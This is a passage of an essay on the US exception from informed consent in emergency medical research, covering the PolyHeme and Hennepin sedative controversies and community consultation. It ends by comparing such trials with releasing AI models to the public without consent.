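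But closer monitoring should also catch treatments that work unusually well, and only one of the 68 trials stopped for that reason. A review of 96 acute stroke trials found a similar rate of early stopping (41%), but about 10% stopped because the treatment worked, 8% for futility and one trial for safety. The stroke trials all appeared in leading journals, which may be more likely to publish successes, so the comparison is not quite fair. Still, it suggests that treatments tested under the exception fail more often than most.

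Feldman and colleagues reviewed 41 trials in the docket, covering 46,964 patients, 96% of whom were enrolled without consent. Of the 24 trials designed to show that a new treatment was better, only two succeeded. Many of the treatments were associated with harms, including higher mortality, neurological damage and heart attacks. Boards approve these trials partly because patients might benefit directly, but in most cases that benefit did not appear, though a trial that shows a treatment is useless can still protect later patients from it.

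### What published reports leave out

Journal articles are the easiest record for an outsider to find. *A 20‐year Review* (Klein, Moore and colleagues, 2018) examined 28 published trials, 24 under the FDA's exception and four under the matching HHS waiver. Only 13 articles (46%) reported community consultation, and ten (36%) reported public disclosure. Seven described a way to opt out, although boards do not always require one. Thirteen gave some justification for enrolling people without consent, by the review's low standard of mentioning at least one of the rule's eight criteria.

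The low rates show that a reader usually cannot tell from the main article whether the researchers met the conditions for proceeding without consent. Researchers may have consulted people even if the article doesn't mention it, because medical journals limit the length of articles and some teams publish their consultation separately, as Lewis and colleagues did for the sedative trial. Michelle Biros, one of the reviewers, told Relias Media that articles often discuss the logistics of the requirements but explain less well why the trial needed the exception.

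### The PolyHeme trial

PolyHeme was a blood substitute made from chemically modified human haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. Its maker, Northfield Laboratories, wanted to test it on injured people in shock from blood loss. The FDA approved the trial in March 2003, and it eventually ran at about 30 trauma centres in 18 states.

The trial had an ambulance phase and a hospital phase. In the ambulance, patients received either PolyHeme or saline, a salt solution that replaces lost fluid but does not carry oxygen. In hospital, the saline group received blood as needed, as in ordinary care. The PolyHeme group kept receiving PolyHeme instead of blood, up to six units over as long as 12 hours. Staff tried to get consent for the hospital phase, but if they failed, the patient stayed in the trial.

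Three bioethicists, Kenneth Kipnis, Nancy King and Robert Nelson, objected to the hospital phase in an open letter to review boards. Senator Charles Grassley, then chair of the Senate Finance Committee, later attached their letter to one of his own (Grassley 2006). The exception applies only if existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory. The bioethicists accepted that this was true in ambulances, which do not carry blood. But hospitals have blood, the standard treatment for this kind of shock. They agreed that comparing the experimental treatment with blood in hospital was worthwhile, as long as the patients consented. They argued that the exception would cover almost everyone if "unsatisfactory" meant anything short of perfectly safe and effective.

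The bioethicists also asked why the hospital phase lasted 12 hours, when trauma centres like these usually receive patients within an hour of injury. They suspected that the trial was imitating battlefield conditions, where wounded soldiers can wait much longer. If so, patients in American cities were bearing extra risk for the benefit of soldiers overseas, and the communities consulted would gain little from the trial.

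Northfield said it had followed the regulations "scrupulously". According to Medical Device Daily, it pointed out that the FDA had approved the plan and 32 review boards had examined it, and argued that blood might not be the best early treatment for trauma. In *Controversial blood trial continues*, a spokeswoman told Agres that evidence was growing that early transfusions harm the immune system. This is a good argument that doctors were uncertain which treatment was better, but the exception requires more than uncertainty. The company would have done better to argue that nobody had rigorously tested blood for this use, since the FDA's later guidance counts such treatments as unproven.

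The term is still unclear. Roger Lewis, an emergency physician, told Relias Media that researchers cannot tell whether the exception covers a trial that aims to raise survival from 80% to 90%. He would like the exception to cover more treatments, while the PolyHeme critics wanted it read narrowly.

### Refusals that other boards may not have heard about

Several boards noticed the problem with the hospital phase and withheld approval. Companies are supposed to pass on such refusals, but the three bioethicists could not confirm that anyone had formally reported the objection to the FDA, or that the boards approving the trial knew about it. The bioethicists tried to get a list of the boards but did not receive one in time. Their query on an online forum for review boards got four replies, all of which agreed with them and none of which came from a board that had approved the trial.

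Grassley could say only that "an unknown number" of boards had turned the trial down. The company's 32 reviews are therefore weaker evidence than they seem, because they do not show what share of boards approved the trial or whether the approving boards had considered the main objection.

Boards also reached different decisions after similarly poor consultations. At Loyola University Health System in Chicago, staff took more than 20 steps to reach the public, including a website, a phone line and two-hour meetings. Goodman (2004) reports in *Nonconsensual science* that the meetings drew between zero and five people on average, and that some attendees were investors. Loyola's board approved the trial. Grassley (2006) wrote in a letter of 23 February that researchers in Oregon had suspended their participation because they could not get local approval after poorly attended meetings.

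### Two federal offices disagree

The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the part of HHS that advises on protecting people in research, agreed with the bioethicists. A letter from the Senate Finance Committee (2006) describes OHRP's attempts to persuade the FDA. OHRP raised a complaint about the hospital phase in June 2004, met FDA officials in August and wrote to the acting commissioner in November. It also thought the consultation had played down the hospital phase, understated the risks and overstated the benefits.

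The FDA replied in March 2005. It had asked Northfield for more documents for the docket and discussed clearer consultation materials for sites where the trial had not begun. These steps did not help people at sites already enrolling patients, where the consultation was over, and they left the hospital phase in place. OHRP then proposed a joint review of how the exception was working. Seven months later, the FDA answered that it was doing its own review first.

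OHRP officials told the Senate Finance Committee that they would never have approved the trial. But the FDA had claimed sole jurisdiction over it, so they could only keep writing to the agency.

### The earlier heart attacks

On 22 February 2006 the Wall Street Journal reported on an earlier trial of PolyHeme in surgery for abdominal aortic aneurysm, a swelling of the body's main artery. Medical Device Daily repeats the newspaper's figures. Ten of the 81 patients who received PolyHeme had heart attacks, and two of those ten died. None of the 71 who received real blood had a heart attack.

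If the heart attacks had nothing to do with which group a patient was in, the probability that all ten would fall in the PolyHeme group is

(81 × 80 × … × 72) / (152 × 151 × … × 143) ≈ 0.0014

or about 1 in 700. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation. But the calculation cannot separate the effect of PolyHeme from that of the way doctors managed patients' fluids, which Northfield's chief executive blamed for the deaths.

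The dispute was mainly about disclosure. The Wall Street Journal said that Northfield had not made the results public. BioCentury's *Northfield off on WSJ report* (2006) gives the company's response that it had given the FDA the full data, that three publications had come out of the study, and that it had never discouraged publication. BioCentury's *Northfield releases PolyHeme ANH data* (2006) records that the company released the heart attack figures in March 2006, about six years after the trial had ended. CIRCARE, an advocacy group, quotes the newspaper as saying that Northfield had told trauma doctors about the heart attacks in confidence. Many of the people consulted therefore could not take the heart attacks into account, although the doctors and the regulator could.

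Grassley began his inquiry the day after the newspaper's report. He asked the FDA how it had overseen the trial and whether the public had heard about the earlier harms, and he requested a list of every trial under the exception since 1996. In October he complained that HHS was more than 200 days late in answering him (Senate Finance Committee, *Grassley asks HHS Secretary to review ethics of FDA-approved research*, 2006). The FDA held a public hearing on the exception the same day, but the PolyHeme trial was already over. A few hospitals had suspended enrolment during the controversy, and three of them had resumed.

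### The result

Northfield announced its first results in December 2006. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Northfield shares fall on clinical data*, 46 of 349 patients given PolyHeme had died (13.2%), compared with 35 of 363 in the control group (9.6%). BioSpace's *Northfield Laboratories Blood Substitute Misses Phase 3 Trial Goals* (2007) reports that in May 2007 the company said PolyHeme had failed to meet the trial's main goals for mortality and safety.

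The difference in deaths was not statistically significant. Duke Health, which enrolled seven of the patients, took this to mean that the outcomes were similar, but the trial was too small to show that. A rough 95% confidence interval for PolyHeme's effect runs from about one fewer death per 100 patients to about eight more.

FDAnews' *Deaths Reported Among Patients Given Northfield's Blood Substitute* reports that the company said most of the excess deaths seemed to be among people whom the trial's own protocol excluded. This may excuse the product, but if true, it counts against the way the trial was run, because researchers enrolled people without consent who were not eligible under the approved plan.

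The data monitoring committee had reviewed deaths and side effects four times during the first 500 enrolments and found no significant trend that called for a change. It may have been right on the figures it had, since even the final difference could be due to chance. A team led by Charles Natanson later found stronger evidence by pooling 16 trials of five blood substitutes, including PolyHeme. *FDA said to have ignored blood substitute dangers* reports that these products raised the risk of death by 30%, and that 59 patients who received them had heart attacks, compared with 16 controls. A committee that sees only one trial can easily miss a danger of this size.

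### A way around the safeguards

Researchers at Hennepin County Medical Center in Minneapolis tested sedatives on agitated people without using the emergency research exception. They enrolled more than 1,700 patients without prior consent in four studies between 2014 and 2018, two by paramedics and two in the emergency department. Carome (2021) explains in *Outrage of Month* that the hospital's review board had waived consent because it judged the risk to be minimal. That judgement meant the researchers did not have to apply the exception's safeguards.

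FDA inspectors examined the board's records in August 2018. They found that it had approved four studies without consent and without determining that they met the criteria for an exception, according to Mezher (2018), in *FDA Inspection Finds Minnesota Hospital Violated Informed Consent, IRB Rules*. Under the consent rule at issue, section 56.111(a)(4) of Title 21, a board must make sure that researchers will seek consent wherever the regulations require it. RegDataLab's *FDA Inspection 1063044* lists three other citations, concerning safeguards for vulnerable patients (56.111(b)), fast-track review of ineligible studies (56.110(b)), and the board's initial and continuing reviews (56.108(a)(1)).

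The inspectors' findings about the board concerned consent, but the warning letters that the FDA sent to two lead researchers in May 2021 concerned a different rule. In the letter about the paramedic studies, *Jon B. Cole, MD* (2021), the FDA cited the researcher for testing drugs without its permission under sections 312.20 and 312.40(a), which require a researcher to have an investigational new drug application in effect before starting this kind of trial.

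The FDA had warned of some of the dangers in advance. In 2014 the lead researcher applied to compare two sedatives, haloperidol and the anaesthetic ketamine. The agency told him that paramedics could not reliably exclude pregnant women and children by appearance, and that ketamine should be used with caution in people who had been drinking. He withdrew the application and ran a very similar study without one. It enrolled a pregnant woman, and a second ketamine study enrolled two children. In the first study, 25 of 64 patients given ketamine (39%) needed a breathing tube, compared with three of 82 given haloperidol (4%).

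The researcher argued that these were ordinary treatments, which paramedics could choose freely. The FDA answered that the date determined which drug a patient received, and that the ambulance service's medical director had removed the other drug from the ambulances. When paramedics asked for haloperidol back to treat people who could not be in the study, he refused because it would reduce the number of patients in the ketamine group.

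Journalists and campaigners brought the studies to public attention. The Star Tribune, a Minneapolis newspaper, reported in June 2018 on police officers who had urged paramedics to sedate people, some of whom became subjects in the research. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, complained to the FDA in July, and the FDA began its inspection about two weeks later. A hospital spokesman said in the Star Tribune's *FDA: Hennepin Healthcare flouted patient safety rules in sedation studies* (2018) that the inspection was part of a roughly five-year cycle. Even if he was right, the inspectors arrived almost two years after the first ketamine study had ended. An outside audit that the hospital paid for found no wrongdoing, according to the Star Tribune's *FDA finds Hennepin Healthcare doctors violated patient safety laws in sedative studies* (2021).

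The FDA introduced its own minimal-risk waiver only after these studies. The waiver would not have made them lawful, because the FDA found that the studies significantly increased patients' risks. But with the waiver in place, more depends on boards judging risk correctly, which Hennepin's board failed to do.

In October 2021 the FDA accepted the researchers' promises to correct their practices. Public Citizen petitioned the agency to disqualify the researchers and the board from such research, and to make the hospital tell all the patients that the studies had violated their rights. According to The Hospitalist, the FDA denied the petition, and the hospital said the decision "validates the changes" it had made since the studies closed.

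## Is community consultation a token exercise?

Participation is tokenistic when it appears to give people influence but cannot change the decision. The best-known account comes from American city planning. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, Sherry Arnstein (1969) drew on three federal programmes for poor neighbourhoods, including Model Cities, where she had been chief adviser on participation. She argued that citizen participation means citizen power, and that without power it is an "empty ritual".

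### Arnstein's ladder

Arnstein's ladder has eight rungs, ordered by how much power citizens have over the result. The last column of the table gives the nearest equivalent to each rung in a trial under the emergency research exception.

| Rung | Arnstein's label | What citizens can do | In an emergency trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation, 2. Therapy | Nonparticipation | Be "educated" or "cured" by officials | A meeting held only to win support |
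| 3. Informing | Tokenism | Hear | Public disclosure |
| 4. Consultation | Tokenism | Hear and be heard | Community consultation |
| 5. Placation | Tokenism | Advise from a few seats on a board | A few residents on a review board |
| 6. Partnership | Citizen power | Negotiate with officials | Not required |
| 7. Delegated power, 8. Citizen control | Citizen power | Hold most of the seats, or run the programme | Not required |

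Arnstein accepts that informing and consulting people can be legitimate first steps, but she objects to officials who stop there and measure participation by how many people attended meetings or answered a questionnaire. Reports on emergency trials contain many such figures. The sedative trial went a little further by giving six patients votes on its steering committee. On Arnstein's ladder, this would be placation if the other members could easily outvote the patients, and otherwise something closer to partnership.

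Delib's *Arnstein's Ladder of Citizen Participation*, a blog post from a consultation company, argues that citizen control is sometimes entirely the wrong way to involve people, although the ladder seems to imply that a higher rung is always better. The company has an interest in defending consultation, but emergency research supports its point. If 60% of a city voted for a trial, the vote would not give researchers the consent of the other 40%.

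Two of Arnstein's examples also suggest that a low rung need not be a token one. In New Haven, Connecticut, officials presented 300 residents with a proposal for federal money that the residents had not helped to write. When people complained, the officials asked for a show of hands on each component, such as a health clinic. An observer compared this to "asking who favors motherhood". In Denver, planners wanted to offer consumer education because local shopkeepers overcharged people. Residents pointed out that the shopkeepers also gave them credit and cashed their wage and welfare cheques, and the planners agreed to create credit institutions instead. The Denver residents were only consulted too, but they changed the plan because the planners were still willing to drop it.

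### What the critics object to

In 2006 the FDA held a public hearing on whether its framework for emergency research was adequate (Federal Register, 2006). Community consultation drew the most discussion. Complaints about consultation, then and since, combine several criticisms that need different evidence.

One criticism is that researchers consult people after fixing the design. Arnstein made the same complaint about city officials who told residents about their plans late. *A Formative Qualitative Study on the Acceptability of Deferred Consent*, on emergency research in Malawi, recommends engaging communities before researchers apply for ethical approval. The US rule requires consultation before enrolment, but a company may have settled the protocol by then.

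In the sedative trial, the timing of consultation varied by hospital. The first hospital began consulting while the plans were in draft. According to the dates Lewis and colleagues give, the other five began in September 2023, 17 months after the first had started enrolling patients. People in those cities could still influence how staff spoke to families, and their review boards could refuse to take part. But they could hardly change which two drugs the trial compared, because a change would have made the earlier results of little use.

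Critics also object that no level of opposition automatically stops a trial. Tisherman (2018), a trauma surgeon who runs such trials himself, confirms in *Defining “Community” and “Consultation” for Emergency Research* that there is no standard for how much support a study needs. Boards can still refuse approval, but when researchers in Oregon failed to get it for the PolyHeme trial, the reason was poor attendance, not opposition.

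A third complaint is that researchers choose whom to consult and how. Some of this criticism came from within emergency medicine. FDAnews' *Public Comments Suggest Changes to Rule on Emergency Exceptions to Informed Consent* quotes the Society for Academic Emergency Medicine and a coalition of resuscitation researchers as saying that existing methods "have not resulted in broad representation". The American College of Emergency Physicians said it was still unclear which community to consult, who could represent it and what the consultation was for. The Federation of American Hospitals wanted the FDA to encourage review boards to attend at least one consultation.

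Researchers sometimes correct a poor choice of whom to consult. Tisherman's trial tests rapid cooling of patients whose hearts stop after a gunshot or stab wound, most of whom are young black men. In Pittsburgh, the team began with town halls and meetings with two local bodies, one on human relations and one on minority health. Both bodies saw the potential benefit but doubted that the team was reaching the people at risk. The researchers then used hospital injury records to choose areas for a random telephone survey, and placed questionnaires in the trauma clinic. Tisherman reports no change to the trial itself.

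A trial of emergency fluids for severely ill children in Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda shows how much freedom researchers can have where the US rule does not apply. Maitland, Molyneux and colleagues (2011), in *Use of deferred consent for severely ill children*, explain that they informed hospital staff and parents on the wards, but not chiefs and community leaders. They left these leaders out because few patients were involved in Kenya, suitable representatives were hard to identify in Tanzania and Uganda, and they worried about starting rumours. That worry may have been justified, but researchers who avoid people likely to spread alarm may also avoid people with good objections.

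Another criticism is that nobody has to show what consultation changed. *Clinical research without consent in adults in the emergency setting* (Lecouturier, Rodgers and colleagues, 2008) observes that researchers do not have to show how successful a consultation was, and that little evidence exists as a result. The Council on Government Relations had asked the FDA in 2006 for more help assessing effectiveness. Two decades later, the sedative trial's organisers still kept no count of the changes they made.

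Finally, researchers might complete the required activities without caring about the answers. Maitland and colleagues note that people sometimes confuse consultation with giving out information. The sedative trial's checklist might seem to encourage this, since it required each hospital to complete at least four consultation activities, some chosen from a menu. But all six hospitals carried out in-person surveys, which were optional, and completed between 51 and 348 each.

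### What consultation can do without a veto

The FDA does not treat consultation as a replacement for consent. However, Lecouturier and colleagues cite a survey of 530 emergency department patients and visitors in which 45% considered consultation and public notification a reasonable substitute.

In 2005 the bioethicists Neal Dickert and Jeremy Sugarman proposed other goals for consultation. *Evaluating community engagement in global health research* summarises them: to protect communities better, benefit them more, make the research more legitimate, and let communities share responsibility for it. People with no power to decide can still serve the first two goals by telling researchers something they did not know.

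The TiME dialysis trial shows how too little consultation can hurt a study. It assigned some clinics to give new patients sessions of at least 4.25 hours, when the usual average was about 3.5. The trial stopped early because too few patients kept to the longer sessions. The team thought this was mainly because patients did not want to stay longer than others at the same clinic, and that more consultation beforehand might have led to a better design. TiME was not an emergency trial, but patients could point out the same kind of problem in one.

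Sharing responsibility is a more doubtful goal. People who could not have stopped a trial are not responsible for it in the way the company and the board are. If the trial goes badly, the company might cite the consultation to spread the blame. The goal makes more sense when people help design the trial. *Losing the tombola* describes a consultation held while researchers were still writing the protocol for a mental health trial in areas affected by conflict. Community leaders considered what researchers could reasonably ask of one participant and how the study might affect everyone else.

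Defenders of the rule can also answer that the review board has the power to refuse. *Protecting Communities in Biomedical Research* argues that some kinds of community call for both consent and consultation, and others for consultation alone or no added protection. A tribe with its own government, for example, has a body that can give or refuse consent. The people in a city who may have a cardiac arrest next year have no such body, and giving a veto to whoever attended a town hall would let a handful of people decide for all of them.

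This is a good reason not to give the meeting a veto, but without one, consultation has influence only if the board takes objections seriously.

Patients' later approval is also some evidence that boards are approving the right trials, since widespread anger would be strong evidence that they were not. Lecouturier and colleagues describe a study that enrolled 531 patients and asked for consent afterwards, in which only six families reacted negatively. Most of the PAMPer patients and relatives interviewed were also glad of the enrolment. But families who do not complain may not have approved, and people judge partly by how the treatment turned out. Later approval also does not show that consultation worked, because researchers could ignore every comment and still run a trial that patients liked.

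### A default or a legal duty

In *The ethical value of consulting community members in non-emergency trials* (2024), Emily Largent, Steven Joffe, Neal Dickert and Stephanie Morain defend consultation for a different group of trials, which pose minimal risk and often compare treatments already in use. Boards can waive consent for these trials without requiring consultation. Largent and her colleagues argue that researchers should consult by default, and that this duty is stronger the more a study affects patients' care. They want consultation early enough that researchers could still change the study or drop the plan to waive consent.

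Consultation had a modest but real effect in COMPASS, a trial of care after a stroke. Researchers asked former patients about a handout. The patients did not want it to imply that usual care was inferior, because they thought this could interfere with recovery. The researchers kept revising the handout until the patients were satisfied.

Largent and colleagues fear that a legal requirement to consult communities could become "a mere box-checking exercise", and they do not argue for one. They admit that some researchers may consult for show, giving "a veneer of acceptability" to a waiver the community would reject, but they argue that a few bad actors do not make consultation worthless.

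The worry about box-ticking is reasonable, because a regulator can require a meeting more easily than it can require people to listen. But if consultation is only a voluntary default, the researchers least interested in other people's views can skip it. The case for a legal duty is also stronger in emergency research, where the risks are greater. Largent and colleagues themselves note that expectations are high there because of the stakes, and they do not propose removing the FDA's requirement. It may be better to keep the duty and require things that are harder to fake than a meeting.

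### How the charges stand

| Charge | Verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation comes after the design is fixed | Partly upheld | Early sessions shaped some plans, but some communities are asked about a trial already under way |
| No level of opposition stops a trial | Upheld | The rule sets no limit, although a board may refuse |
| Researchers choose whom to ask and how | Upheld | Boards review the plans, but samples have often differed from the patients enrolled |
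| Nobody has to show what changed | Upheld | The FDA recommends reporting changes but does not require it |
| Consultation turns into box-ticking | Unproven | There are examples on both sides, and nobody has counted them |

The three charges supported by the evidence concern what the rule allows. They do not show that researchers usually abuse their freedom, for example by choosing people who will say yes. Testing the charge of box-ticking would require comparing many protocols before and after consultation to see whether the changes matched what people had asked for. Researchers do not have to keep the necessary records or report changes, which helps explain why the charge remains unproven.

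### Criteria for participation that is not token

These weaknesses suggest six criteria. None is specific to medicine, so they can also apply when an AI company asks the public for its views.

1. The organisers ask people early, before the plan becomes expensive to change.
2. At least one important question is still open, and the organisers say which.
3. The people asked are a fair sample of those who will bear the risk, including those likely to object.
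4. Whoever makes the decision answers the main objections in writing.
5. Somebody independent of the organisers can stop or delay the project because of what people said.
6. The public can see what people said, how the decision-maker answered and what changed.

A consultation can succeed without meeting all six criteria. The Denver residents changed a plan they apparently had no power to stop, but they depended on the planners' goodwill. The criteria are meant to give people some influence even when the organisers would rather not listen.

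Asking early is not enough if people do not know what they can change. Arnstein describes surveys in which poor mothers said they most wanted small playgrounds. Most answered without knowing their options, and she thought they might have ranked playgrounds lower had they known free health insurance was possible. In the sedative trial's later cities, an honest invitation would have explained that the drugs had already been chosen but that people could still influence how staff told families about the trial. Some questions are never open locally, such as whether to allow research without consent at all. Lecouturier and colleagues say that the US, Canada and the EU developed their rules on this with little public involvement.

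A fair sample does not always have to be large. If a share *q* of the people at risk would raise a particular objection, the chance that a random group of *n* people includes none of them is

(1 − *q*)ⁿ

If one person in five has a particular objection, a meeting of four people will miss it 41% of the time, while a group of 14 will miss it less than 5% of the time. For an objection held by one person in 50, a group needs 149 people to do as well. The sedative trial's nine town halls drew 156 people, or about 17 each, which is enough to hear a common worry in each city but not a rare one. The calculation assumes that people attend at random and speak up, which they often do not. That is a reason to recruit people deliberately, as Pittsburgh's researchers eventually did, rather than wait to see who comes.

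The FDA's rule meets the fourth criterion only when a board refuses a trial. A written answer is needed most when a board approves one, because approval exposes people to risk.

A board, rather than the people consulted, can hold the power to stop or delay a project. It could decide beforehand that if, say, more than a quarter of the people surveyed would refuse to take part, the researchers must respond and the board must meet again. Opponents would then have a definite effect on the process without having a veto. Fixing the question and the threshold in advance would also prevent researchers from choosing the most flattering figure afterwards.

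Delay makes other patients wait longer to learn whether a treatment works. Consultation and disclosure for the sedative trial already took an average of 139 staff hours per hospital. A second board meeting would add little, but a long dispute could make some trials impracticable. The threshold should therefore be high enough that ordinary disagreement does not hold up every study.

A public record would have helped in the PolyHeme case, where critics could not find out whether the boards that approved the trial knew of other boards' objections. The people consulted could also use it to see whether they had wasted their time. Arnstein quotes a woman in a heavily surveyed neighbourhood who complained that nothing came of the questions, except that the interviewer got $3 an hour and "my washing doesn't get done that day".

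## How far does the comparison with AI deployment hold?

The emergency research exception governs experiments, so anyone who applies its lessons to AI has to explain in what sense releasing a model is an experiment. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, the philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2015) calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience of using it to judge its risks and benefits. Google Glass, a computer worn like spectacles, was experimental in this sense, while a new bridge of a familiar design is not. In his view, introducing such a technology into society is a social experiment even if nobody set out to run one, because some effects will appear only in use.

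New AI models fit this description well. Developers test them before release, but Mollen (2025) points out in *LLMs beyond the lab* that standard tests can miss abilities nobody thought to look for and cannot measure social effects such as lost jobs. Linnet Taylor goes further in *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, calling generative AI "an extreme case of unregulated experimentation-as-innovation". She thinks limiting this experiment is a matter of legitimacy as well as safety, because the public is its subject and not the experimenter.

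### Selling a product is not research

A company that releases a model can object that it is selling a product, not doing research. Kroes (2015), in *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems*, denies that introducing a new technology is an experiment in the scientific sense. Scientists control the conditions of their experiments, and Kroes thinks control loses its usual meaning in a system that includes society, according to the *Editors' Overview* of a collection on the subject. Martin Peterson (2017), in *What is the Point of Thinking of New Technologies as Social Experiments?*, criticises three possible motives for comparing new technologies to experiments. Van de Poel's reply, *Why New Technologies Should be Conceived as Social Experiments* (2013), restates Peterson's earlier objection that the comparison replaces the old question of whether a technology is ethically acceptable.

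Kroes may be right about the word, but it would be odd if a company could escape a researcher's duties by learning less from the risks it creates. In *Prototype Ethics*, a study of technology tests in everyday settings, Mollen (2025) examines four possible reasons for regulating university research more strictly than company tests: its dangers, its setting, its aims and the professional role of the researchers. He rejects the first three because university research and company tests can both be dangerous or harmless, take place on public streets, and have commercial or social aims. He is less sure about the fourth, but notes that medical researchers did not readily accept ethical rules at first either.

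Different rules also make it easier to evade the stricter ones. In 2012 Facebook changed the number of cheerful and gloomy posts that some users saw, to find out whether those users' own posts would change. Cornell University researchers worked on the study, but Cornell's review board decided it had nothing to review because Facebook had already collected the data. Mollen does not accuse the researchers of deliberately avoiding review, but others could use the same arrangement to do so.

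His argument covers only deliberate tests, not the broader idea that every new technology is an experiment. He also accepts that equal treatment could mean relaxing the rules for universities. Some doctors want something similar in medicine, where a doctor may choose between two standard treatments out of habit but a researcher needs approval to compare them. *Exception from Informed Consent and Waiver of Informed Consent*, a workshop report on emergency care research, says that preventable cardiac arrests went unnoticed in ordinary care until a trial revealed them. The case for safeguards in AI therefore has to rest on the risks people bear without agreeing to them, whatever the activity is called.

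### The conditions one at a time

The emergency rule requires that the patients' lives already be in danger. In the hypothetical release from the earlier discussion of risk, which has 100 million users, the 10,000 endangered bystanders are in no danger until the company releases the model. They would also bear the risk for the benefit of different people, even if it is true, as the company might argue, that the model will speed up medical research and that patients will die if its release is delayed.

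Existing treatments must also be unproven or unsatisfactory. The alternatives to a general model are hard to identify because people will use it for thousands of tasks. An older model may already do most of them well enough. Critics of the PolyHeme trial objected that hospitals had blood, and critics of a release could similarly point to the previous model. They would have to compare the models separately for each use, which a decision about the whole model does not allow.

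The release clearly fails the requirement of a prospect of direct benefit, since the bystanders gain nothing. Van de Poel drops this requirement when he adapts medical ethics to technology. On benefit, his 16 conditions require only a reasonable expectation of social benefit and a fair distribution of hazards and benefits. He also drops the requirement that benefits outweigh risks, because people know too little about an experimental technology to compare the two. This omission is realistic, but it lets a company proceed on much weaker evidence than a drug trial needs.

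A release comes closest to meeting the condition of impracticability. Mollen describes an "identification problem", in which researchers often cannot tell whom a public test will affect. They therefore cannot ask those people for consent, compensate them, tell them about the test afterwards or protect those who are especially vulnerable. But the problem varies with the setting. Amazon knows who works in a warehouse where it tests a robot, while police who test cameras on a busy street do not know who will walk past. An AI company knows many of its users, but not the bystanders its system affects. Since the FDA expects researchers to use consenting patients where they can, the company should first learn what it can from volunteers and sealed tests.

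Some critics think researchers give up on consent too easily. Mollen quotes the political scientists Rose McDermott and Peter Hatemi: "If one can manipulate millions, then one can consent millions." Their examples are billboards, broadcasts and phone alerts, which can tell millions of people about a test but do not record whether they agree to it. The engineering ethicists Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger proposed instead that a group of similar people consent on behalf of everyone affected. Van de Poel argues that if the group must be unanimous, a single member can block the technology, and if a majority is enough, the result is no longer really consent.

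The rule sets no maximum number of patients, but researchers state in the trial plan how many they need and stop enrolling when they reach that number. The hypothetical release has more than 2,000 times as many users as there were patients in all 41 trials in Feldman and colleagues' review combined, and it has no equivalent stopping point.

It must also be possible to stop a trial. *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems* gives this as one of the main reasons for treating an innovation as an experiment. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, at least until too many businesses depend on it, but it cannot recall a model that people have downloaded.

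Knowing when to stop is harder still. A monitoring committee compares patients who got a drug with similar patients who did not, but a general release has no comparison group. Suppose a country already has 50,000 serious frauds a year, and the model causes ten more. Even if each fraud is independent of the others, chance alone typically moves the yearly total by about

√50,000 ≈ 224

in either direction. Ten extra cases would be invisible, and it would take roughly 450 before a statistician had good reason to suspect more than chance. The company may do better by searching its own records for misuse, if it still runs the model and people outside can check what it finds.

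The last condition is an independent body that can refuse. In most countries a company can release a general model without anyone's prior approval.

### A narrower deployment fits better

Suppose an ambulance service wants an AI system to listen to emergency calls and pick out cardiac arrests. The service gets 100,000 calls a year, of which 1,000 are cardiac arrests. Its call-takers miss 250 of them and the system would miss 100, so 150 more patients would get the fastest response. Many of these patients are unconscious, and nobody could ask for consent in time. The service could run the system in randomly chosen weeks for a year and return to the old method if patients did worse.

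Some of the risk still falls on other people. If the system wrongly flags 2% of the other 99,000 calls, it will send 1,980 unnecessary urgent ambulances, about 13 for each additional cardiac arrest it finds, and any of these could delay help for someone else. But nobody knows beforehand whether the system will help or delay them, so everyone in the city faces the risk and might also benefit. This is much closer to a fair exchange than what bystanders to the general release get.

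How much control the system has also matters. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials* quotes a trial of an automatic alert in patients' electronic records. The trial's researchers did not seek consent because the alert added to ordinary care, staff did not have to respond, and harm was unlikely. Similar reasoning could apply to a system that only prompts a call-taker, provided that call-takers feel free to ignore it, but not to one that sends the ambulances itself.

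| Condition | Drug for cardiac arrest | AI for emergency calls | General model release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent need among those exposed | Yes | Yes, for many callers | No |
| Unsatisfactory alternatives | Yes | Yes, if staff miss many cases | Depends on the use |
| Prospect of direct benefit | Yes | Yes, before anyone calls | For users, not bystanders |
| Consent impracticable | Yes | Yes | For bystanders, less so for users |
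| Limited numbers and duration | Yes | Yes | No |
| Way to stop | Yes | Yes | Only while the company controls the model |
| Independent body able to refuse | Yes | Yes, if a review board oversees it | Usually not |

The ambulance system might run on the same general model that the company wants to release. A board that approves the ambulance system has judged only one use of that model, so its approval is no evidence about uses that nobody has listed.

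### Trials that enrol whole groups

In a cluster-randomized trial, researchers assign whole groups, such as hospitals or villages, to one treatment or another. If a village gets a new water treatment, a resident who objects will probably drink the water anyway. These trials therefore resemble an AI release more closely than drug trials do.

The main international guidance on cluster randomised trials, the Ottawa Statement of 2012, still requires individual consent by default. A research ethics committee may waive consent only if the study would otherwise be infeasible and poses no more than minimal risk. A mayor or hospital director with the proper authority may permit a trial on the group's behalf, but may not consent for its members. If the trial could substantially affect the group's interests, the researchers should consult it. For AI, this suggests that a government can authorise a release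 but should not describe its decision as the citizens' consent.

Medical trials already enroll large numbers of people without prior written consent. *Systematic review of approaches to informed consent in recent high-impact clinical trials* (Propes, Casey et al., 2026) covers 149 trials published over a year in the two leading US clinical journals. Fifteen, or one in ten, did not require written consent in advance. Those 15 enrolled nearly 2.8 million people, 93% of all participants, although a single trial accounted for a large share. Ten of the 15 assigned whole groups rather than individuals. Only one used the consent exception for emergency research, and it enrolled 49 patients in the United States.

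The 93% is a poor precedent for releasing AI models without consent, because 13 of the 15 trials had an ordinary waiver, which requires minimal risk. Medicine thus allows research without consent in small emergency trials that carry substantial risk, and in enormous trials if the risk is minimal. Neither route was designed for a frontier release, which affects an enormous number of people and carries a risk that may be more than minimal and that nobody can measure well beforehand.

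Even the minimal-risk route would need changing, because it is based on the risk to each person. If 100 million people each face a one in a million chance of serious harm, the expected number of victims is 100. Reports of medical trials also do not always explain why consent was waived. *Informed Consent in Pragmatic Trials*, a survey of 1,988 trials that test treatments in everyday care, found 165 reports of a waiver, of which only 76 gave a justification.

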